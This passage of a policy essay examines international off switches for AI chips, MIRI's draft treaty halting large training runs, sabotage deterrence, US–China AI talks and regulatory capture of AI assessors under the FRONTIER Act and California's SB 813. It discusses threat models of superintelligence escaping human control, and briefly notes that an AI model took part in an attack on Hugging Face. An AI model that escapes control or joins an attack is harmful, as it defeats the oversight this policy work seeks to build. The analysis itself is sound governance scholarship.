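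The volunteers also have no say in which domains appear in the signed root of the system. At the end of February 2022, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's .ru domain. ICANN refused two days later, and the division of the key played no part in its decision.

### What cryptography cannot split

A quorum of signers has power only over chips that contain the right public key, and the factory decides which key goes in. A state with influence over the factory could insert its own key or leave the lock out of some chips. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and then taking apart a random sample of finished chips to look for changes. Petrie and colleagues want the supply chain monitored in a way that satisfies every party. Even then, a state that could make its own chips could leave the agreement by producing some without locks, although the others would probably have time to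 react.

A few firms in the supply chain can already block the production of new AI chips, though no treaty gave them that power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC dominates fabrication and packaging, ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. It concludes that halting production of new chips is feasible because so few firms are involved. Even if a treaty required five governments to agree before disabling a chip, a government with authority over one of these firms could still act alone to stop the next generation from being made.

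A rule that a chip needs three of five signatures protects its owner only if no single party can rewrite the rule. If the rule is in firmware, whoever signs the firmware could change it to require only one party's signature, so the holders would have to divide the firmware key in the same way as the licence key. Nvidia's current chips start only with validly signed firmware, so a quorum added to them by a software update would depend on whoever controls Nvidia's signing process, and on the American laws that Nvidia must obey. Petrie's permanent circuits would avoid this danger, but nobody could then correct a mistake in the rule without replacing the chips.

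Whoever controls a building can turn off its electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten count this as an advantage for an international agreement, because an operator can cut power to every chip in a monitored facility from one point. But it also means that requiring all five key holders to sign a shutdown order cannot protect an AI company from the government of the country where its data centre stands. The requirement protects the company only against foreign key holders, because the local government can send in the police without any signatures.

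Signatures also cannot make an unwilling host state cooperate. If the quorum refuses to renew its permission and the host can break the locks, the remaining options are sanctions or force.

Key holders are subject to the governments where they live, which can subpoena them, freeze their bank accounts or imprison them. Shared ownership does not prevent this kind of pressure. The United States pressured SWIFT, a bank-messaging cooperative owned by thousands of banks around the world, into following its sanctions policy. In a three-of-five scheme, a government with authority over three holders controls the key, and one with authority over two needs only one more. Limiting each state to two holders would stop any single state from approving or blocking an action alone, and would require holders from at least three states. Two close allies could still combine their votes. Choosing holders from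 rival states would make that much less likely, but it would also make it harder to get three to agree in time to stop a dangerous system.

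## The case for an international off switch

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, would begin with two key holders, the United States and China. They fear that developers will create *artificial superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it, and that it would probably kill everyone. A national veto would only delay this. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain a couple of years before somebody else did.

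### Building the switch before agreeing to use it

MIRI's Barnett and Scher propose that states first build the laws, institutions and technology needed to find AI chips and check how they are used. Governments could later halt frontier AI work if they chose to. The halt would last, possibly for decades, until experts could justify their confidence that work could safely resume. Barnett and Scher think the first step should be uncontroversial, because the same tools would help against terrorism and international instability even if superintelligence proved less dangerous than they expect.

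The tools also take time to build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it will take another two to five years to develop chips that states could reliably monitor from a distance. A government that started building them only after a disaster would have to rely on inspectors and police, and would have more chips to find.

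But the first step is more controversial than Barnett and Scher suggest. Whoever holds the tools while states decide whether to use them could already misuse them. The switch would also become less effective as states waited. Scher and colleagues point out that before a dangerous model exists, governments only have to control training. Afterwards they would also have to control how people use the model, which takes more intrusive monitoring and might be impossible. Their draft agreement would therefore halt the largest training runs as soon as it took effect, as well as build a switch.

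### What the draft agreement would ban

MIRI published the draft in November 2025. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one-tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but further training of those models above 10²³ FLOP would be banned. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can tell in advance what a model trained with a given amount of compute will be able to do. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP.

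Suppose 1,000 chips each sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the rate of an H100. Together they perform 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. The same calculation for other numbers of chips gives these times:

| Chips | Time to 10²² FLOP, where approval becomes necessary | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.2 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.6 days |
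| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The draft leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because their owner could pass the lower limit in a week but would need two years to reach the upper one (first row). Occasional visits to a large data centre would not be enough, since its operator could break the ban within a few hours (last row).

Within 120 days, each state would have to find every larger cluster on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely if the chips had to be moved. States would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would at first stay on site, because Scher and colleagues do not trust the security of current chips. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn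 them off.

The agreement would also cover production, from making the chips and their memory to installing them. Any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The governing council could cap annual output so that no state could stockpile chips, leave the agreement and race ahead.

None of this would be enough if developers kept finding ways to do more with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit could produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. To keep the same control, the agreement would have to lower the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 chips to less than one, which would mean inspecting personal computers. The draft therefore bans research that would make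 general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

Research is harder to inspect than data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. But they say a small group could work on a different kind of AI using ordinary hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a follow-up on how to check compliance, leaves open which research an agreement should prohibit. Under the draft, a technical body would decide this, and so determine what thousands of scientists were allowed to study.

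### Who decides

The draft puts an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, in charge of a Coalition Technical Body that would do the daily work. The council would appoint the body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once. Every positive decision by the council would need consensus, meaning that no member objects, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

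Other countries could join the agreement, but could join its council only if the council's members agreed. They could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, and the council might invite some of them to its discussions. An amendment would bind them as soon as the council's members agreed on it.

The United States and China would each be able to veto medium-sized training runs. The developer would submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site, wherever in the world it was, and approve the run in writing. A university in Brazil could therefore lose its project because of a quarrel between the two governments.

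Critics of this structure can object that vetoes would freeze the council. If the two powers disagreed about relaxing the ban, it would stay in force, which Scher and colleagues count as protection against short-term pressure. But a veto would also block enforcement. A *challenge inspection*, which lets inspectors into a suspected secret site within 24 hours, would require the council's consensus, so China and the United States could each stop inspections on their own territory. The draft models this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

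The council would also have to agree that a state had broken the rules. Barring a member from voting on its own conduct would not work while there were only two members, because only the accuser would be left to vote. The draft lists remote deactivation as a possible way of enforcing the limits, but the council would control that too, so neither member could switch off the other's chips unless the other agreed.

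Scher and colleagues' solution is to leave some powers outside the council. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with them. Any party with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could also take what the draft calls *protective actions*, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The council would review each action afterwards, but an acting state with a seat could veto a finding against itself. A deadlock would therefore block peaceful remedies while still allowing states to use force.

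### Leaving and refusing to join

A member could leave if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, wording taken from arms-control treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with six months under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which had a 15-year term. The AI agreement would have no end date. During the notice period, the departing state would have to send its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places abroad that the council approved, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no treaty with comparable exit terms. Leaving would require the United States to give up a large share of the world's AI hardware, so it would probably leave only if it had already decided to ignore that requirement.

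A state could also stop cooperating without formally leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START as perhaps the closest precedent and notes that Russia suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START, and accused the United States of violations. Under the draft agreement, a state that did the same would be in breach, but it would not start the 12-month period in which it must give up its chips.

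Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft's articles. American and Chinese officials could install "mutual killswitches" in large clusters, so that either government could permanently shut off the other's chips. Chips could instead require operating licences from several governments, or the two countries could keep important data centres in other countries, which could seize them if a member left the agreement. The kill switches would avoid a deadlock in the council, but either side could use them in a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan.

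A state that never joined would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines to make them, and could buy other advanced chips only with authorisation. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would usually begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Protective actions could follow, including against a former member. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. They also cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb and kept its programme despite sanctions. North Korea's example is more relevant to a state with nuclear weapons, since few governments would risk bombing such a state's data centres.

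### An agency, a chip treaty and an allied project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explores ways to control frontier AI without stopping it. National regulators would come first, and each large training run might eventually need their approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then align national rules and check that governments enforced them. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy.

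A second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the agency's rules by denying advanced chip imports to countries whose regulation the agency had not certified. This resembles the NPT's bargain, in which countries give up nuclear weapons but can use nuclear energy. States would first register each chip under its own identification number, then add random audits and eventually security features inside the chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers.

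Under this scheme, the exporters would open the market to any country that met the standard. Buyers would therefore find it easier to accept than a chip that Washington could switch off, although the exporters could still set the standard. The scheme would do little about a country that could make its own chips, and nothing about chips already delivered.

Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out the largest training runs together. It would start with a pilot project, absorb the remaining frontier projects and later seek agreements with adversaries. One well-guarded project might be safer than several run by competing companies, and allies would have some influence over it. But Scher and colleagues would object that nobody, including an international body, knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. China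 would also have reason to think it was losing a race. Belfield thinks these institutions may take years or decades to build, and assumes that AI progress will continue to depend mainly on compute.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes an arrangement that would need no treaty. Under *mutual assured AI malfunction*, a state would hesitate to race for superintelligence because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They could corrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, in an extreme case, bomb the data centre. Every major power would then hold a veto over the others' most ambitious AI projects.

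Barnett and Scher think that states threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects might slow development without much cooperation, but they doubt that this would remain stable. Each state would have to be able to see its rivals' projects and damage them, so security would have to keep out terrorists but not foreign spies. Deterrence would become less reliable if a state hid its data centre, or if frontier training no longer needed many thousands of chips. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium, and both risks as low under an off switch and halt. They favour the off switch, and their ratings assume that it works.

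The two approaches are closer than the ratings suggest, because the draft agreement also relies on threats of sabotage, which it calls protective actions. The agreement would add a shared definition of what is forbidden, inspections that could clear an innocent state and a duty to explain each attack publicly. A state that mistook a rival's ordinary data centre for a superintelligence project would have a chance to discover the mistake before attacking. That chance would be valuable even if the council rarely agreed on anything else.

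### Could rivals trust it?

China might suspect the United States of hiding chips, and the United States would suspect the same of China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 1% of the lower figure remained hidden, those 1,000 chips could reach the banned level in less than 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000.

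The proposal would look for hidden chips using sales records, satellite images, electricity use, interviews and whistleblowers, and member countries would offer the whistleblowers asylum. The low compute limit also provides a margin of safety, because a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is unlikely to be a superintelligence. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1,000 hidden chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. This margin depends on the ban on research, because better methods would make the hidden chips more useful. The research ban is also the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

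*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a hypothetical American-Chinese pause as a game between two governments. In the model, both countries gain from a lower risk of catastrophe and lower development costs, and these gains can pay for verification. But each still has an incentive to advance in secret. A country that discovers cheating in time restarts development if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. Between equally capable countries, the agreement holds only if a cheater would need a long lead to gain a decisive advantage. Verification therefore has to be fast as well as accurate, and a pause that begins when the two countries are close to superintelligence would leave less time to catch a cheat.

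### Would it entrench the powerful?

The draft would also favour countries that already make chips. They could sell AI chips to other members with a presumption of approval, but selling the machines that make the chips would need the council's consensus. China could veto India's chip factory even if India joined the agreement and accepted every inspection. The ban on research into better chip manufacturing would also make it harder for India to develop its own machines.

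Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects the existing balance of power and could take in more members. They expect other countries to join once they understand the danger, partly because members would get access to AI infrastructure. The United States and China would also bind themselves, and America would give up its lead. The NPT supports part of this reply, because it has 191 parties even though it lets only five of them keep nuclear weapons. But the reply is weaker for chips than for models, because the two powers would stop training larger models while their existing factories could continue to make chips. Enlarging the council would also require both to agree, and would add another veto.

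Taiwan is a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would object to treating it as a state. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's position under the NPT, which it has promised to follow without being a party. Taiwan would then accept inspections under rules made by a council on which China had a veto and Taiwan had no seat.

The same council could become answerable to nobody else. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse the power to centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training and track researchers. They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because one to ten people might then control the first superintelligence. To limit abuse, they propose multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

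How persuasive this is depends on how likely superintelligence is. Someone who expects it within a few years may accept the tracking of researchers as the lesser danger, while someone who doubts it is coming would see surveillance with no corresponding benefit. The draft's safeguards are also weak. The council could recall the director-general, but no independent court would hear complaints against the council, and the halt would have no end date. Either power could keep the restrictions in force for the rest of the world after the danger had passed. A rule that the agreement lapses unless members renew it would protect people from the council, but it would weaken a halt that is meant to be hard to undo.

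### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The United States and China, whose governments would have to agree to an off switch, have started to talk about AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks are about the kind of system MIRI fears.

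On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, reports that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day.

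The agenda that Bessent described does not include a shutdown arrangement, and neither government has announced one. Washington could use an incident channel to tell Beijing that an American system had escaped, but the channel would not oblige anyone to stop it. Scher and colleagues propose six stages towards their goal. The second includes such a channel and advance notice of large training runs, though the two governments have not promised such notice. Negotiations on a training ban come in the third stage.

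Xi asked in Shenzhen for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the regional summit there that the United States opposed, and would not allow, any "globalist" regulation of AI or anything that would control or stifle it. That rules out MIRI's agreement for now, but not further talks. The two leaders expect to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

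## Do the licensed firms come to control the licensing authority?

Every scheme described so far needs someone to judge whether an AI system is dangerous, and the companies that build these systems know the most about them. In Wheeler's account, broadcasters got the public duties attached to their licences weakened over the years. If AI companies did the same, the government would formally hold the veto, but the companies it licensed would have the most say over when to use it.

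### What counts as capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when regulated firms steer a regulator's decisions towards their own interests and against the public's. A company that persuades a regulator to drop a useless test has not captured it, because the change benefits the public. A foolish decision that no company influenced is not capture either.

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Established firms with political power often prefer rules that keep newcomers out over subsidies, which attract newcomers who want a share. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not allowed a new long-distance carrier since its creation in 1938. Companies tend to win such contests because each has a great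 deal at stake, while millions of customers each lose too little to organise.

The Board's later history shows that an industry can also lose. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, against the wishes of most large carriers, and then abolished the Board.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss distinguish two degrees of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new agency. Under *weak capture*, industry influence makes the regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Weak capture is a reason to repair a licensing system, and only strong capture supports the conclusion, common among critics who expect capture, that there should be no AI licence.

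Carpenter and Moss also argue that anyone alleging capture should be able to say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it because the industry intended that shift and worked to bring it about. A regulator that companies have persuaded to ask too little of every firm may be as captured as one they have persuaded to shut out newcomers.

### Why frontier AI is exposed

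Few companies would need a frontier licence. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, reserves its strictest duties for developers that have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill focuses on only a handful of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A regulator with so few licensees would deal with the same lawyers and engineers year after year, and would have few other companies to compare each one with.

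The companies also control much of the evidence. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The model METR used belonged to the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an investigator that couldn't pay for the computing itself could work only as long as the company under investigation chose to help.

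People also move between government and the AI companies. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study of industry influence by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, describes Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. The study also mentions a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer who went to work for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Neither case proves that a company received a favour, and a government that hired nobody from the industry would struggle to find people who understood the models.

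A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this costs them nothing extra and forces their competitors to catch up. Part of the FRONTIER Act works this way. Developers would write their own plans for managing catastrophic risk and hire auditors to check that they followed them, though the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the plans. Such a law can still serve the public if the leading companies' procedures are the best available. The danger is that it stays at the level those companies found convenient.

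### What seventeen interviews can show

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes. The experts worked in government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, with a few in Europe. The interviewer showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts picked each of some of these ways.

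| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, jobs and access to computing | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
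| Status | Officials' deference to technical expertise or famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage, for example through sponsored content | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of rule-making or standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

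The experts mostly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is Stigler's main concern. One of those three thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Most of the experts did not believe companies had already captured American AI policy.

These counts show which methods the experts thought of, not how often those methods work. The list may have prompted some of the answers. The sample was not random, and Wei and colleagues contacted nobody who currently worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies could not give their side. The United States also had no general-purpose AI rules in force for anyone to distort. The experts named 14 goals for regulation. This makes capture hard to diagnose, because people who disagree about the public interest will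 also disagree about whether a company has defeated it.

### Aircraft and drugs

Regulators in other industries have existed long enough to have a track record. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in June that AI regulation should follow the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with mandatory tests and the power to block unsafe models. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes his proposal at length.

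The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees and deal with them directly. At Boeing, company managers have chosen and supervised them since the late 2000s.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor reading. In September 2020, the House Transportation Committee's final report blamed Boeing's mistaken assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency.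 In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's request.

Some of this was deception rather than capture. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software. Overruling specialists to suit a manufacturer comes closer to capture, but it still looks like the weak kind, since American airlines had an excellent safety record throughout this period and hardly anyone thought passengers would be safer without the FAA. Congress kept the delegation and in December 2020 required the FAA to approve the engineers manufacturers chose.

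Drug approval has a better record. The manufacturer must show that a drug is safe and effective, but employees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review the evidence and make the decision. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to clear thalidomide despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in countries that had allowed it.

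Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that cover part of the cost of reviewing their applications. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months to about 14. The share of drugs that later left the market for safety reasons had risen slightly, but the increase was too small to show that the fees had made reviewers careless.

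The FDA has had lapses too. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, although none of its outside advisers had accepted the key trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The following year, an inquiry by two House committees found that the approval process was "rife with irregularities". Agency staff had worked unusually closely with the manufacturer, Biogen, and had failed to keep proper records of many of their contacts.

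Industry money supports reviews in both systems, but a drug company can't choose its reviewer, supervise the reviewer's work or hire someone else after a bad result. Boeing's managers could choose and supervise their reviewers. Two industries are a small sample, but they suggest that control over who does the checking matters more than where the money comes from.

### Choosing and paying the assessor under the FRONTIER Act

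The FRONTIER Act would create a system closer to the FAA's. It would license private assessors, called *independent verification organizations*, rather than AI models. Each of the largest developers would have to hire an assessor to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. At least every six months, the assessor would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a finished report before the government saw it.

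The developer would choose the assessor and presumably pay it. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result in the separate yearly audit of whether a developer has followed its own plan. It has no such ban for the licensed assessors, and leaves their conflicts of interest and funding to regulations that Commerce would write. It also has no rule on dismissing an assessor after a harsh report.

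The assessor has a reason to resist pressure because it could lose its licence. The Under Secretary for AI Security, a Commerce official, would have to revoke the licence if the assessor lost its independence, misrepresented its methods or let them become obsolete. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke it if a model the assessor had verified turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the assessor had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed this approach, argues that competing assessors who are held accountable for real-world results can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can.

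The threat of losing its licence deters an assessor from leniency only if Commerce is likely enough to catch it. Suppose an assessor has three clients, each paying $10 million a year, and a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing one of them. The expected cost of honesty is $3 million a year. If a lenient report carries a 1% chance that the model fails and Commerce revokes the assessor's licence, the expected cost of leniency is 1% of its $30 million annual revenue, or $300,000. The chance of revocation would have to reach 10% for the two costs to be equal. These figures are invented, and a good reputation might also attract clients, but catastrophes are rare enough that an assessor could go easy on its clients for years without anyone finding out.

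The standard also leaves room for leniency. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the benefits of a model nobody has used yet are easy to exaggerate.

The assessor could not block a release. After an unfavourable report, the developer would have to describe what it had done or intended to do in response, and the assessor would give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill doesn't require the developer to follow the assessor's recommendations. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps earlier.

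### Who can challenge a lenient decision

A company that loses a licence or receives a shutdown order will usually appeal, but it has no reason to appeal a decision that was too generous. The law therefore has to give someone else the right to challenge those decisions.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General could sue developers that broke the rules, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports. State officials answer to different voters, so an industry that had won over federal officials would still have to deal with them. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. The violations are also mostly procedural, such as failing to hire an assessor or hiding documents from one.

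People harmed by a model could rarely sue the assessor. The bill protects licensed assessors from claims over catastrophic harm unless someone died or suffered serious physical injury because of the assessor's *wilful misconduct*, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Following the bill's requirements and Commerce's guidance would rule out a finding of wilful misconduct. If an AI system destroyed a business's computers, the business would have no claim against the assessor that had approved the safeguards. This protection would encourage more organisations to become assessors, but it would remove the threat of being sued, which makes many other professionals careful.

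Competitors and members of the public would get no special right to challenge an assessor's licence or report. They could report safety incidents to Commerce, which could ignore their reports but would have to review those from developers. Developers would publish redacted assessments, and state attorneys general could ask Commerce to review redactions that seemed excessive. The GAO would report each year on how independent the assessors were.

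The bill would also make its emergency orders the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use the older powers that Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act leaves in place, which would protect companies from improvised orders. But if the companies had captured the Commerce Department, no other department could act in its place. Nor could the states, because the bill would override their laws on audits, incident reports and the disclosure of catastrophic risks.

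*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the bill with Obernolte, was reworking it to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### California's voluntary system

California already has a law on private assessors, SB 813. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify as assessors and when the state can suspend or remove them. The grounds for suspension or removal that the agency is to consider include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.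 A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 lets a company pay its assessor market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. The assessor must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control. However, developers don't have to hire an assessor, and an assessor can't stop a model. Firms therefore have less reason to capture California's assessors than if they needed permission to operate, though they could still use a favorable report to reassure customers.

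A favourable audit report could also help a company in court. If someone sues over harm that its AI system caused, the fact that the system passed an audit is relevant but not conclusive. The company would therefore gain something from a lenient audit.

The companies' influence on the law was visible but limited. The version before the Assembly committee in July would have created a seven-member commission with two seats for businesses that develop or use AI. The final law drops the commission and gives the work to the state agency, which must set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers will help write the criteria for judging their employers, but rivals may notice if one company tries to skew a rule in its favor.

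### When companies support their own regulation

Leading developers' support for audits has added to the suspicion that the rules suit them. But the committee's analysis of SB 813 does not list OpenAI or Anthropic among the bill's registered supporters, and TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed it. Both companies did publicly support Illinois's SB 315, which would require large developers to hire outside auditors every year. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

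A company might support a rule because it fears the danger, because it expects some regulation anyway and prefers a single standard, or because it hopes to burden its rivals. Its public statements would look the same in each case, so it is more useful to ask which companies the rule burdens. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties fall on companies that spend billions, and Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so a start-up would be exempt for a long time. Stigler's account of regulation as a barrier to entry therefore fits the Act poorly. It fits ControlAI's proposed compute licence better, because even small sites would need one.

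The one-way thresholds create the opposite risk, because companies could lobby Commerce to exempt more of them, but nobody could persuade it to cover a smaller developer whose model had become dangerous. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared this kind of weakening.

Anthropic has also suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they don't depend financially on any one developer. The Assembly committee quotes this proposal from Anthropic's policy framework. Anthropic may expect to do well under strict evaluation, but the proposal would reduce its own control over the assessors, and a company trying to capture them would be unlikely to make it.

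### Keeping the assessor independent

The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

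An AI regulator could copy most of this. Developers would pay into a fund, Commerce would assign the assessors, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. In the earlier example, a harsh report would no longer cost the assessor $3 million a year, because the client could not dismiss the assessor. Repeating a test would be harder than in Gujarat, where anyone with the right instrument could measure a chimney's emissions. No instrument measures whether a model would help a terrorist, so two honest teams might disagree. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce order an extra assessment to check an earlier finding. That assessment could serve as the repeat test if the department chose the assessor.

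Rotation would also weaken the bond between assessor and client. American law requires the partner who leads a listed company's financial audit to step aside after five years, and EU law generally requires such companies to change audit firms after ten. Research on whether changing firms improves audits is mixed, partly because a new auditor takes time to learn the business. AI companies would need several competent assessors to rotate among. Business groups opposing AB 1405 described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent", and governments would probably have to fund new assessors before requiring rotation.

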